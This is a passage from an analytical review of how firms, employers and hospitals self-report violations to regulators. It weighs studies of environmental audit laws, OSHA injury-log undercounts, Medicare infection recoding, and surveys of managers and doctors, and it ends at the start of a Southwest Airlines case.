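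Two other studies went beyond disclosure. Khanna and Diah jointly estimated whether facilities audited themselves and whether they complied with the Clean Air Act, because firms that choose to audit may already be more law-abiding. Guerrero and Innes examined toxic emissions and inspections, using totals for each industry in each state from 1989 to 2003.

| Outcome | Effect of privilege | Effect of immunity |
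|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the EPA (Short and Toffel) | No evidence of an effect | Some evidence of an increase |
| Self-auditing (Khanna and Diah) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Compliance with the Clean Air Act (Khanna and Diah) | Lower | Not significant |
| Toxic emissions (Guerrero and Innes) | Lower | Lower if limited, higher if sweeping |
| Government inspections (Guerrero and Innes) | Fewer | Fewer if limited, more if sweeping |

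The lack of any significant effect on auditing weakens the argument, made by supporters of the state laws, that firms needed protection before they would search for violations. However, large companies may run a single audit programme for all their plants, which a law in one state would hardly affect. A law might still have affected smaller firms, which Khanna and Diah did not study.

Critics of the laws worried instead that leniency would make firms careless. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, shows how this could happen. Suppose a plant has a 50 percent chance of an accidental violation unless it spends 8 on prevention. Inspectors find a fifth of violations, and the fine is 100, including the cost of repairs. The plant expects to pay 10 if it does nothing, so it spends 8 on prevention. The regulator then offers to charge only 10, again including repairs, for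 a violation that the plant finds in an audit and discloses. If the audit costs 1, the plant can give up prevention and expect to pay 6 in total.

But a second plant, for which prevention costs 12, was already risking violations instead of preventing them, and it left most of them unrepaired. Under leniency it also audits, discloses and repairs them, at an expected cost of 6. Leniency has therefore made the first plant less careful and the second more honest, so the environment could end up better or worse.

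Guerrero and Innes see the same trade-off in their results. Suppose an industry has 10 accidents a year, each causing harm of 100, and self-audits let firms respond faster, which reduces the harm per accident to 60. If limited immunity makes firms slightly less careful and accidents rise to 12, total harm still falls from 1,000 to 720. If sweeping immunity makes them much less careful and accidents rise to 18, total harm increases to 1,080. This would explain why limited immunity was associated with less pollution and sweeping immunity with more.

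Their explanation depends on firms auditing themselves more, which Guerrero and Innes didn't measure and Khanna and Diah couldn't find. Inspections fell under privilege laws, perhaps because plants needed less supervision, but Guerrero and Innes note that inspectors may also have found visits less useful once they could no longer use a firm's audit report as a guide.

Privilege was associated with less pollution in one study and worse compliance in the other, but these findings may not conflict because the studies measured different things. A plant can break the Clean Air Act by keeping poor records while its emissions fall, and large companies may have reacted differently from the rest of their industry. Any study of emissions in the United States also faces the difficulty that facilities report their own releases to the national Toxics Release Inventory. If a privilege law affected the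 honesty or accuracy of these reports, reported pollution could change without any change in actual pollution.

### The threat of getting caught and the cost of confessing

More inspections make it riskier for a firm to hide a violation, while leniency reduces the penalty for disclosing one. The industry complaint lumps these effects together as a single threat of enforcement. The studies of inspections and of immunity are therefore compatible, and a regulator could encourage disclosure by inspecting more often and punishing disclosed violations less.

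In the model of self-reporting, though, inspections encourage disclosure only if firms gain something from it. The Audit Policy generally offered firms reduced penalties for disclosing, so the finding that inspections encourage voluntary disclosure applies to regulators that do the same. A regulator that inspected just as often but penalized disclosed violations in full might receive almost no voluntary disclosures. Firms whose violations had caused serious harm faced something close to this, but Audit Policy records can't show how many stayed silent.

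The evidence that leniency matters is weaker than the evidence on inspections, because it rests largely on state laws that are hard to tell apart. The kinds of violation firms disclosed provide some indirect support. Firms mostly disclosed paperwork violations, for which the EPA forgives nearly the whole penalty, and seldom disclosed violations that had saved them a lot of money. A firm would do this if it were weighing the penalty for confessing against the risk of getting caught, although paperwork violations are also less embarrassing and less likely to lead to lawsuits.

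None of these studies isolates the effect of larger fines, which in theory could either encourage or discourage disclosure. The data are also old. The EPA moved disclosures online in 2015, and if this made reporting easier, firms may now disclose violations they would once have considered too minor to report.

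## Injury and infection records checked against independent counts

Unlike most environmental violations, injuries and infections often appear in a second record, such as a compensation claim or a medical chart. Researchers can use that record to check what employers and hospitals told the authorities.

Comparing two injury records is misleading unless both cover the same events. In the United States, a cut that needs stitches belongs in the employer's injury log, but a compensation database limited to absences of more than three days will omit it. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988) identified 20 quantitative studies of errors in employers' injury records but relied on only three. Eight of the others concerned different questions, and nine compared employers' records with compensation claims or similar sources without adjusting for what each source was supposed to contain.

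Different causes of a low reporting rate should leave different patterns of error. If an employer hides injuries because a high count brings an inspection, most of its errors should lower the count, and its reporting should improve once inspections no longer depend on the count. An employer that doesn't know which injuries to record should make errors in both directions. If employers underreport because hardly anyone checks the records, reporting should improve when false records become easier to detect, even if honest reporting has the same consequences as before.

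### How many injuries are missing

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. Employers have to keep a log of work-related illnesses and of injuries that need more than first aid. In 1987 OSHA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles national injury figures, checked these logs at about 200 factories in Massachusetts and Missouri. Inspectors rebuilt each log from medical records, compensation reports and interviews with employees, then compared the rebuilt version with the original. This took an average of 40 hours per factory, four times as long as a typical planned inspection.

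According to GAO, the original logs were missing about 25 percent of lost-workday injuries, those that keep someone off work or on restricted duties. About 23 percent of the employers had left out at least one. The factories weren't a representative sample of either state. Many of the records the inspectors used came from the employer, so the inspectors may have missed injuries that nobody at the factory had documented.

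Workers' compensation claims provide a more independent check. Every year the BLS asks a large sample of employers to report the injuries in their logs. Nestoriak and Pierce (2009), in *Comparing Workers' Compensation claims with establishments' responses to the SOII*, call this survey the country's primary source of data on nonfatal work injuries. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, matched cases from the survey with compensation claims in six states from 1998 to 2001. They matched on details such as the worker's name, the employer and the date of injury, and included only cases that kept the worker off the job long enough to qualify for compensation, usually more than three days.

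Some injuries appear in neither source. To estimate how many, Boden and Ozonoff used a method that biologists developed to count wild animals:

total injuries = (survey cases × compensation claims) ÷ cases found in both

In Washington State, the survey represented about 110,000 injuries, and 95 percent of them also appeared among the 200,000 compensation claims. If the claims also included 95 percent of the injuries the survey missed, there were about 211,000 injuries in total, and the survey captured 52 percent of them. That share rose to 55 percent after Boden and Ozonoff adjusted for differences among workers, injuries and employers.

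The calculation assumes that an injury in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the other source. This is doubtful, because employers influence both. An employer that discourages a worker from reporting an injury may keep it out of both the log and the compensation system, and the method will then underestimate how many injuries are missing. Boden and Ozonoff therefore repeated the calculation, assuming that the odds of a compensation claim were five times as high for injuries in the survey as for injuries missing from it.

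| State | Share of injuries in the BLS survey if the sources are independent | Share if the odds of a claim are five times as high |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 76% | 71% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 53% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 53% |
| Oregon | 56% | 45% |
| Washington | 55% | 52% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 37% |

If the sources were independent, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in the six states. Boden and Ozonoff also cite a Michigan study of longer absences, which found that the survey captured only 32 percent of cases, and a 1998 Dutch study, which estimated that employers reported 36 percent of workplace injuries to the government. *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), an article in the BLS's own journal, gives estimates of the American undercount from 20 to 70 percent of all cases, but also describes a debate about whether the undercount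 is significant.

Employers answer the BLS survey from the same log that an OSHA inspector would read. An employer that keeps injuries out of the log for fear of OSHA will therefore also leave them out of its survey answers, even though the BLS doesn't fine anyone and keeps individual employers' answers confidential.

Boden and Ozonoff mention fear of an inspection as a possible reason for the missing injuries, but say they don't know the main reasons. Filling in the log is generally a minor task for whoever does it. An injury may come to light after the employer has returned the survey. Workers have little reason to check the log, because they lose nothing if their employer leaves an injury out, whereas they can lose benefits if they don't file a compensation claim. Some employers also wrongly assume that an injury doesn't belong in the log if it doesn't qualify for compensation. Boden and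 Ruser had earlier found that laws making compensation claims harder to file reduced the number of injuries reported in the BLS survey by 10 percent. These laws didn't change OSHA's penalties or the rules on what to record, so reporting can fall substantially for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

### An exemption for low injury rates

One OSHA policy gave employers a direct reason to leave injuries out of their logs. From 1981, an inspector arriving at a factory for a planned safety inspection first used its log to calculate the number of lost-workday injuries per 100 full-time workers. If this rate was below the manufacturing average, the inspector left without looking at the factory floor. About half of planned safety inspections ended this way in fiscal year 1984.

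The average rate was later 4.2 lost-workday injuries per 100 workers. A factory with 100 workers and 5 such injuries could get below the average by leaving out one, while a factory of the same size with 12 would have to leave out 8. One with 3 was already below it. Factories slightly above the average therefore had the strongest temptation to underreport.

OSHA didn't apply its records-check policy to low-hazard industries, and some states with their own safety programmes didn't adopt it. Ruser and Smith used these differences in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (1988) to compare how reported injury rates changed after 1981 at 3,059 factories. They estimate that the policy reduced reported rates by 5 to 14 percent, depending on the statistical model. GAO, describing the same research, puts the reduction at no more than 7 percent. Inspectors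 hadn't visited the factories in the sample, so employers were probably responding to the prospect of an inspection.

Ruser and Smith had only the employers' own injury figures, with no independent count. They acknowledged that some of the fall may have been a real improvement, since a factory could also get below the average by preventing injuries. But officials in four of the states that had rejected OSHA's policy told GAO that it encouraged employers to under-report.

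Combining this estimate with the 1987 audit shows roughly how much of the underreporting the exemption could explain. Suppose factories have 100 lost-workday injuries and record 75, as the audit suggests. If the exemption reduced recorded injuries by 5 to 14 percent, the factories would have recorded about 79 to 87 without it. The exemption would then explain only 4 to 12 of the 25 missing injuries, even if none of the reduction came from better safety. The two studies covered different factories, and OSHA had begun to weaken the exemption by 1987, but the comparison suggests that employers had other reasons for most of the omissions.

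The exemption also left dangerous factories unexamined. From January 1986, OSHA fully inspected every tenth factory on its list regardless of its injury rate, and GAO reviewed 148 of these inspections. Inspectors found serious violations at 60 percent of the 50 factories with below-average rates, compared with 76 percent of the 72 factories at or above the average. Recorded injury rates were therefore some guide to danger, but not enough to justify skipping the inspection. These figures don't show how many of the 50 had falsified their logs, because a factory can be dangerous for years before anyone gets hurt.

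GAO found clearer signs of abuse among the 65 employers that OSHA had cited for significant record-keeping violations. Nine had previously escaped a full inspection because of their low recorded rates. One was a meat-packing company that had escaped twice and hadn't had a comprehensive inspection since 1982. In 1986 OSHA fined it $690,000 for record-keeping violations.

Under OSHA's policy, a firm could reduce its chance of an inspection by hiding injuries, which it couldn't do in the simplest model of self-reporting. OSHA limited this advantage by inspecting every tenth factory. Kaplow and Shavell similarly have regulators continue to examine firms that confess only to minor violations. California's random inspections avoid the problem, because an employer can't escape one by reporting fewer injuries.

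OSHA weakened the exemption further in March 1988, when it told inspectors to walk through the hazardous areas of every factory they visited. GAO concluded that employers no longer had an incentive to hide injuries. This seems too optimistic, because a factory with an above-average injury rate still received a comprehensive inspection every time, while one with a lower rate might get only the walk-through. OSHA later treated low injury rates as a possible reason to inspect rather than a reason for exemption. Under its *Injury and Illness Recordkeeping National Emphasis Program (RK NEP)* (2009), inspectors checked the accuracy of records at workplaces with low rates in selected industries.

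### Not knowing what to report

The 1987 audit also found that about 36 percent of employers had recorded injuries they didn't need to, the same share as had left injuries out. Of the 70 employers that had left injuries out, 31 had also recorded some unnecessarily. An employer trying to conceal injuries would be unlikely to add extra ones, so many of these employers had probably misunderstood the rules. The guidelines were 83 pages long, and some companies gave the job to untrained, unsupervised junior staff.

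Nearly all of the unnecessary entries were injuries that caused no lost work time, so they didn't affect the rate that OSHA used. Nearly all of the errors that did affect the rate made the factory look safer. This could be a sign of concealment, but the rules would produce much the same pattern without it. A work injury that keeps someone at home always belongs in the log, so confusion about whether an injury needed more than first aid can lead to unnecessary entries only for minor injuries.

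Hospitals provide stronger evidence that people often don't know what to report. Most have an internal system for staff to report incidents that harm patients. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked these systems against cases of harm that his office had already identified among patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. The systems had captured only an estimated 14 percent of the cases, according to the office's report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*.

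The inspector general's office then asked hospital administrators why the other cases were missing. The administrators said staff hadn't considered 61 percent of all cases reportable. Another 25 percent were of a kind staff usually reported, but they hadn't reported these. If the administrators are right, and if fear explained every case in the second group, removing the fear would raise the share reported from 14 to 39 percent at most.

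However, these explanations came from administrators, not from the nurses and doctors who had stayed silent. An administrator may not know that a nurse was afraid of a superior, or may prefer to blame a misunderstanding. The reports also went to the hospital, not to a regulator. The finding is therefore most useful as evidence about the first step in any company's disclosure, because management can't tell a regulator about harm that its staff don't recognise or mention.

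### Fines for not reporting

Regulators can also punish firms for failing to report injuries. In 1986 OSHA greatly increased its fines for false injury records. Until then, it had fined an employer at most $10,000 for breaking a particular rule, no matter how many times the employer broke it. OSHA then began charging up to $10,000 for each instance of an "egregious" violation. If each missing injury counted as an instance, an employer that left out 100 injuries could owe $1 million instead of $10,000.

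OSHA used the new power. In the 21 months from January 1986, it cited 65 employers for significant record-keeping violations and proposed more than $10 million in fines, up from eight employers and $17,000 in 1984 and 1985 combined.

GAO thought the larger fines might encourage more complete records, but didn't measure whether they had. In the same year, OSHA began to weaken its exemption for low injury rates, so any improvement could have come from either change.

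The chance of getting caught remained low. Each year OSHA made about 7,500 planned safety inspections among about 78,000 factories in high-hazard industries, or roughly one for every ten factories. A routine inspection was also unlikely to uncover a false log. In fiscal year 1987, only 8 percent of inspections found any record-keeping violation, and most of those were at employers that had kept no log at all. By contrast, when inspectors rebuilt the logs in the 1987 audit, they found violations at 75 percent of factories. If a routine inspector spots one false log in ten, an employer with a false log has about a 1 percent chance of getting caught each year. A $10,000 fine would then cost the employer an average of $100 a year, and a $1 million fine would cost it $10,000.

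In its ordinary enforcement work, OSHA planned to interview employees and record-keepers rather than rebuild logs, because rebuilding them would have taken time away from safety inspections. At the nine OSHA offices that GAO visited, complaints from workers or unions had already exposed six of 14 significant record-keeping violations.

In January 2015, OSHA began requiring employers in the states it oversees directly to report within 24 hours any work accident that led to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. It received 10,388 reports in the first year, including 7,636 of hospital admissions and 2,644 of amputations (OSHA 2016). *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels 2016) estimated that "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries went unreported. Michaels, who was then head of OSHA, based this partly on claim numbers from state compensation programmes.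 He didn't explain the calculation, so his figure is much rougher than Boden and Ozonoff's estimates.

OSHA responded to most reports without sending an inspector. In 62 percent of cases, it asked the employer to investigate the accident, identify the cause and propose a remedy. OSHA might then confirm the repairs from photographs or blueprints. It inspected about a third of the employers that reported an injury and 58 percent of those that reported an amputation.

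Employers have less to lose by reporting an injury when OSHA asks them to investigate it themselves, much as they would if penalties were lower. If fear of inspection kept employers silent, they should have been less willing to report amputations than hospital admissions, because amputations were more likely to bring an inspector. OSHA could test this by comparing both kinds of report with compensation claims. The result would need careful interpretation, because amputations are also harder to hide or dismiss as minor.

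Michaels offered two explanations for the missing reports. Large employers had filed most of the reports, so he believed that many small and medium-sized employers hadn't heard of the rule. This is plausible, but large employers may have had a larger number of severe injuries, so the share of injuries that each group reported would be better evidence. Michaels also thought that some employers knew the rule but didn't report injuries because they expected little punishment.

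OSHA therefore raised the standard fine for not reporting from $1,000 to as much as $7,000. It also fined one employer $70,000 for deliberately failing to report. Whether these amounts are large enough depends on what employers expect to happen if they report. Suppose that an inspection would cost an employer $6,000 in fines and repairs, and that reporting an injury brings a one-in-three chance of an inspection. Reporting then costs $2,000 on average. If OSHA has a 10 percent chance of discovering an unreported injury, and always inspects when it does, the average cost of silence is:

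| Fine for not reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $700 |
| $7,000 | $1,300 |
| $70,000 | $7,600 |

In this example, the new standard fine is still too small to make reporting cheaper than not reporting, but the $70,000 fine is large enough. OSHA could also reduce the cost of reporting by inspecting fewer of the employers that report. If only one in six reports led to an inspection, reporting would cost $1,000 on average, and the $7,000 fine would be enough.

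Michaels wrote his evaluation soon after the increase, so it can't show whether the higher fine worked. A later rise in reports wouldn't show this either, because OSHA was also planning to publicise the rule among small employers. A better test would compare reports with compensation claims before and after the increase, separately for employers that already knew about the rule. Larger fines for failing to report injuries may have improved reporting, but neither the change in 1986 nor the one in OSHA's second year of severe-injury reports shows that they did.

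Some employers deliberately hid hazards. In one case Michaels describes, a staffing agency reported that a worker had lost a finger at a manufacturer's plant. When inspectors arrived, the manufacturer closed the doors to an entire production line, parked forklifts in front of them, switched off the lights and told the workers to keep quiet. Another employer waited three days to report a fall from a roof. In the meantime, he bought the safety equipment the worker should have had and coached other workers to say it had been there all along.

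The second employer did eventually report, so he would appear compliant in a simple count. Lateness can therefore be a useful measure of candour. A 2025 study in the *BMJ* examined late reports of adverse events by medical-device makers, which must tell the US Food and Drug Administration when their products may have seriously injured or killed someone. A company that reports late can't claim that it never learned of the event. But it may have missed the deadline because its engineers were still examining the device, because too few people were handling complaints, or because it wanted to postpone a recall. Data on late reports also leave out events that companies never report. Late reports would be evidence about enforcement if companies reported faster soon after a warning from the regulator, or more slowly when a report was more likely to lead to a recall.

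### Infections recoded as present on admission

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals to treat certain infections that patients caught in the hospital. It still paid if the infection was present on admission, which usually meant the hospital had detected it within 48 hours. The hospital itself reported which kind it was, so a hospital that recorded one of its own infections as present on admission would still get paid and would also have a better infection rate on Medicare's public website.

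Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for signs of this in almost a million hospital stays from 2009 and 2010. They studied bloodstream infections from tubes in large veins and urinary infections from catheters. They couldn't compare claims from before and after the change, because earlier claims didn't distinguish between the two kinds of infection. They also couldn't tell which patients had actually caught an infection in hospital.

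Bastani and colleagues instead used differences between states' reporting rules. By 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report serious incidents to the state, but some demanded much more detail than others. The study classified eight states as strict because they required at least two of three items: the patient's medical record or billing number, a detailed description of the incident, and its cause. States could inspect hospitals and fine them for deliberately false reports, but unlike Medicare, they didn't impose a financial penalty for the infections themselves.

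Hospitals in the strict states performed better on most measures of care, including death rates, and gave time-sensitive treatment more promptly. They should therefore have caused no more infections than other hospitals and detected at least as many on arrival. But their claims reported more infections acquired in the hospital and fewer present on arrival.

| Type of infection | Expected in strict states if all hospitals report accurately | Difference in strict states, per 1,000 stays |
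|---|---|---|
| Caught in hospital | The same or fewer | 0.52 more |
| Present on admission | The same or more | 1.21 fewer |

Hospitals in the less strict states reported fewer infections that they had caused and more that patients had brought with them. Recoding can explain both results. If a hospital has 10 infections of each kind and records 3 of its own as present on admission, it will report 7 that it caused and 13 that patients brought with them. Sicker patients can't explain both results, because they should have more infections of both kinds.

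Bastani and colleagues estimate that 18.5 percent of the infections that hospitals in less strict states reported as present on admission, or more than 10,000 a year, had developed in the hospital. They call this estimate conservative because it assumes that hospitals in strict states never recoded an infection. It also assumes that the researchers accounted for all relevant differences between patients, which is harder to defend. If recoding were the only difference between the two groups of states, the less strict states' extra infections present on admission would be matched by an equal shortfall in hospital-acquired infections. But the shortfall is less than half as large as the excess. Better prevention in the strict states could explain the gap, as could the wide margins of error in both estimates, but the exact percentage is still uncertain.

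Two earlier reviews of medical charts had reached opposite conclusions. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, reviewers examined 80 records of urinary infections and found that 18 (22.5 percent) had been wrongly coded as present on admission. Federal reviewers examined a few hundred records from across the country and found very little recoding. The Michigan figure describes only one hospital system and, because it is based on 80 records, could easily be off by 9 percentage points in either direction.

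Every state was subject to the same Medicare policy, so the study can't show how much recoding the policy caused. It does suggest that hospitals were more accurate where the state could check their reports. Bastani and colleagues argue that having a reporting system wasn't enough, because the results weren't statistically significant when they compared all 26 states that had one with the rest. This is only partly convincing, because the difference in hospital-acquired infections in that comparison was almost the same size as before, though less precisely estimated. The difference in infections present on admission was less than half as large, which fits their argument better. The requirement to identify the patient appeared to be especially useful, perhaps because it lets an official find the medical record and compare it with the hospital's report.

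Hospitals, particularly for-profit ones, used to exaggerate patients' diagnoses to receive higher payments from Medicare. Bastani and colleagues report that this declined greatly after Medicare increased its audits. They recommend similar audits of hospitals that report unusually many infections as present on admission and unusually few as acquired in the hospital. They also warn that larger penalties for infections could lead hospitals to recode more of them as present on admission. Medicare introduced additional penalties in October 2014, but the study's data end in 2010, so it doesn't test this prediction.

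The study leaves open whether hospitals recoded infections deliberately. Claims staff aren't medically trained, and they work from doctors' notes that are often incomplete. They can use a nurse's note of an infection only if a doctor confirms it. Medicare, state agencies and other organisations may also define a hospital-acquired infection differently. These problems could cause honest errors in either direction.

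Other practices push the errors towards higher payment. Hospitals commonly use software that fills in the highest-paying diagnosis, and staff who are unsure can leave it unchanged. The quality team at one large hospital told Bastani and colleagues that employing someone to check the coding could cost more in a year than the penalty for an infection. A hospital that does not hire a checker will make more mistakes, and it has little financial reason to correct those that increase its income.

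## Surveys and investigated company cases

Injury logs and hospital claims can show that reports are missing, but they seldom show why. Researchers have asked managers, doctors and workers for their reasons. In a few cases, investigators have also read messages that a company's staff exchanged before they spoke to the regulator.

### Environmental managers

*Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance* (1995), a law review article in favour of audit privilege, cites two surveys from the early 1990s. The *National Law Journal* questioned the chief lawyers of more than 200 companies in 1993, and a third of them thought self-audits were risky. In a survey by the Indiana Manufacturers' Association, 66 percent of respondents feared that an authority would use voluntary audit results against them. The article gives only the Indiana survey's preliminary results, which a witness presented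 at a public meeting on the EPA's audit policy. Manufacturers who wanted legal protection had an obvious reason to express fear there.

The lawyers' worries didn't stop most of their companies from auditing. In the 1993 survey, 65 percent of the companies had an audit programme, 18 percent planned one and 16 percent had no plans. Even if every company without plans had a worried lawyer, about half of the worried lawyers would still have worked for companies that audited or planned to.

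The Price Waterhouse survey that the EPA cited covered 369 companies in 14 industries, most of them with at least 100 employees and $10 million in sales. According to Stoner and Miller, 96 percent said they audited partly to find problems before inspectors did. Almost any manager would agree with this, so the figure doesn't show how much less the companies would have audited without inspectors.

Stoner and Miller analysed a survey of 988 manufacturing facilities by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which provides research to state lawmakers. All the facilities reported toxic releases and held at least one major environmental permit. The survey had a response rate of 41 percent. It compared facilities in eleven states that had a law giving audits privilege or immunity, nine that had only an official policy on audits, and fifteen that had neither.

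| | Audit law | Audit policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Facilities that audited at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation from an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing facilities that called fear of enforcement or lawsuits a very important reason | 47% | 36% | 57% |
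| Non-auditing facilities that called having few compliance problems a very important reason | 39% | 48% | 54% |

Johnson and Frey (2000), in *Environmental Auditing Since EPA's 1986 Audit Policy*, report that 88 percent of facilities conducted audits, with no difference between the groups of states. Most managers who knew that their state had an audit law said it had not changed their company's auditing.

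Stoner and Miller conclude that the benefits claimed for the state laws "simply do not exist". They worked for the EPA, which had opposed these laws for years and paid for the survey but didn't write the questions. The results are too weak to support such a firm conclusion. Interviewers asked auditing facilities whether they had *ever* disclosed a violation from an audit, so the answers included disclosures from before the laws existed. The sample was also fairly small. If the facilities were split evenly among the three groups, about 260 in each were auditing, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups was about 8 percentage points. The survey could easily have missed an increase in disclosure from 29 to 35 percent caused by a law.

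Stoner and Miller also say that facilities' main reason for not auditing was that they had few compliance problems, and that the second was fear of enforcement or lawsuits. But in the survey's figures, the two reasons were about equally common, and fear came first in two of the three groups. Only about 200 facilities didn't audit, so even the 10-point difference in fear between states with a law and states with neither could be due to chance.

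Regulators replied that the fear was mostly unfounded, because they rarely used audits in enforcement. According to *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance*, surveys of state attorneys general had found only one such case, but some defence lawyers said that EPA criminal investigators routinely seized audit documents. A low number of cases doesn't prove that the fear was unfounded, because frightened companies may have avoided audits or not written down their findings.

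Companies' responses to EPA offers may be more informative. In 1996, the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest about its Audit Policy and the coming inspections, and twelve of them disclosed violations. In Missouri, 45 rock-crushing companies came forward during a three-month amnesty, even though they had to pay an average of about $20,000. These companies evidently preferred a known cost to the risk of an inspection, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. However, the EPA had singled out both industries, and companies with less reason to expect an inspection might have stayed silent.

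### Hospital leaders

In 2002 and 2003, Joel Weissman and colleagues surveyed chief executives and chief operating officers at randomly selected hospitals in six states. They received answers from 203 of the 320 hospitals they contacted, or 63 percent. According to HealthDay, Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report errors and made some of the information public, Pennsylvania and Florida required confidential reports, and Georgia and Texas had no reporting requirement.

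In a survey funded by AHRQ, the US health research agency, nearly 70 percent of hospital leaders believed that mandatory reporting without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents inside the hospital, according to the agency's summary, *Survey reveals that hospital leaders are concerned*. Almost 80 percent thought such reporting would encourage lawsuits, and more than 80 percent wanted the names of hospitals and staff kept confidential.

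These answers concern publicity and lawsuits more than fines. They are also predictions about other people, made by executives who had their own reasons to oppose publication. Asked about their own hospitals, more than 90 percent of the executives said the hospital would report serious injuries to the state, but far fewer said so about moderate or minor ones. They were probably overconfident, since hospitals' internal systems miss most harm to patients.

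The comparison between states is ambiguous. Leaders in states that already published some information were more willing to have their hospitals named, perhaps because they had found publicity less damaging than expected. But Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* notes that leaders in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents. Nobody checked either group's answers against actual reports.

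### Doctors under different liability systems

Doctors in the United States often blame the threat of lawsuits for their reluctance to admit errors. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) tested this in *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* by surveying 2,637 doctors in Washington, Missouri and Canada, with a response rate of 63 percent. The American Medical Association considered both states to be in a malpractice crisis.

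Attitudes and experiences were similar in the two countries, although the Canadians should have been much more open if lawsuits were the main obstacle. Across the sample, 98 percent of doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, and 58 percent had done so at least once. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. Gallagher told amednews (2006) that the attitudes might come much more from medical culture than from malpractice law.

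The law may still have had some effect. After Gallagher and colleagues adjusted for other differences, Canadian doctors had 1.43 times the odds of greater support for disclosing serious errors. Doctors who believed that disclosure made patients less likely to sue were also more supportive. But the two countries differ in more than their liability systems, and doctors who favour disclosure may persuade themselves that it lowers their risk of being sued.

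In *Choosing your words carefully* (2006), researchers gave the same doctors a description of a serious error and asked which of several scripted statements they would make to the patient. Nearly all the doctors supported disclosure in principle, but only 42 percent chose words that explicitly said an error had occurred. Fifty-six percent would have mentioned the harm but not the error.

Surgeons show the same gap between principle and practice. They were more likely than other doctors to support disclosing serious errors, but only 19 percent of surgical specialists chose to mention the error in their scenario, compared with 58 percent of medical specialists. The two groups read different scenarios, which may explain some of the difference.

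The researchers also varied how obvious the error would be to the patient if the doctor said nothing. When it was more obvious, 51 percent of doctors explicitly mentioned the error, compared with 32 percent when it was less obvious. This experimental result fits the theory of self-reporting, in which people are more candid when they expect others to find out anyway.

### Reasons other than fear

Fear is usually one of many reasons respondents give for not reporting safety problems when researchers offer them several. *Medical errors* found that 55 percent of the staff surveyed at a hospital in Kuwait did not report errors. Respondents blamed the hospital's culture (57 percent), lack of knowledge (48 percent) and complicated forms (38 percent), and also mentioned fear of legal action. *Risk managers, physicians, and disclosure of harmful medical errors* (2010) found that only 39 percent of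 doctors surveyed in the United States knew that their hospital had an error-reporting system, compared with 81 percent of risk managers, so immunity would make little difference to whether many of these doctors reported errors.

People in the same health system can also disagree about whether it punishes too much or too little. In *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, one participant said punishment made people reluctant to report, while others wanted mandatory reporting and stricter supervision. Both views could be right if managers punish staff who admit mistakes and nobody checks on hospitals that report nothing.

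In industry, a worker usually reports an accident to a supervisor. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations about accidents they hadn't reported. How supervisors enforced safety rules predicted under-reporting more consistently than the organisation's safety climate, the general priority it gave to safety. Waiving a company's fine doesn't change how a supervisor treats a worker who reports an accident, so even a generous waiver may have little effect on what reaches the company's managers.

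Managers may also overstate how much the fear of enforcement affects their conduct because it is a respectable excuse. Blaming prosecutors for a missing report looks better than admitting that nobody bothered to fill in the form. But surveys can also miss fear, since companies that are hiding violations have a reason not to take part. More than half of the facilities contacted for the state legislatures' survey did not respond.

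### Coors

Investigated companies are not a random sample, because a company that successfully conceals a problem never becomes a case. The Coors case became well known because the company had reported itself. The Southwest Airlines violations led to a congressional inquiry because FAA inspectors complained, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned the full facts about the Cruise collision only from another agency.

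According to *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance*, Coors spent $1 million on a study of its brewery's emissions, and the study led Colorado's health department to fine the company. Official guidance described emissions from brewing as negligible, and a California report had estimated that a slightly larger brewery would release about 43 tons of volatile organic compounds. Coors found nearly 850 tons, about 20 times as much. In July 1993, the department fined Coors $1.05 million, its largest fine ever for air pollution.

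The state later settled for $237,000, and Coors agreed to spend millions of dollars on equipment that would cut the emissions by a quarter. Full immunity would have spared Coors the fine but not the cost of the equipment, which was its largest expense.

The department denied that Coors had volunteered the information. It said that the law required the company to analyse and disclose its emissions, and that officials had long suspected the brewery of excess emissions. It had issued permits in 1990 and 1991 on the understanding that Coors would do the study. If the department was right, detection was more likely than Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest, since they say that the state would never have discovered the violations by itself. But the department may have suspected the brewery without knowing how much it emitted.

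The Coors case proves that companies had some basis for their fear, because a state used a company's own study to punish it. But Coors disclosed what it found, so the case doesn't show that fear makes companies silent. The company's environmental director predicted that the fine would discourage others from fully assessing their operations, and manufacturers across the country cited the case when they asked for legal protection. But the manufacturers were lobbying, and a prediction is weaker evidence than, for example, an internal memo cancelling an audit because of what happened to Coors.

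### Southwest Airlines

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program lets an airline avoid any penalty for a violation it reports itself, provided that it fixes the problem comprehensively and an FAA inspector accepts the fix. Pilots who report to NASA face no such requirement.

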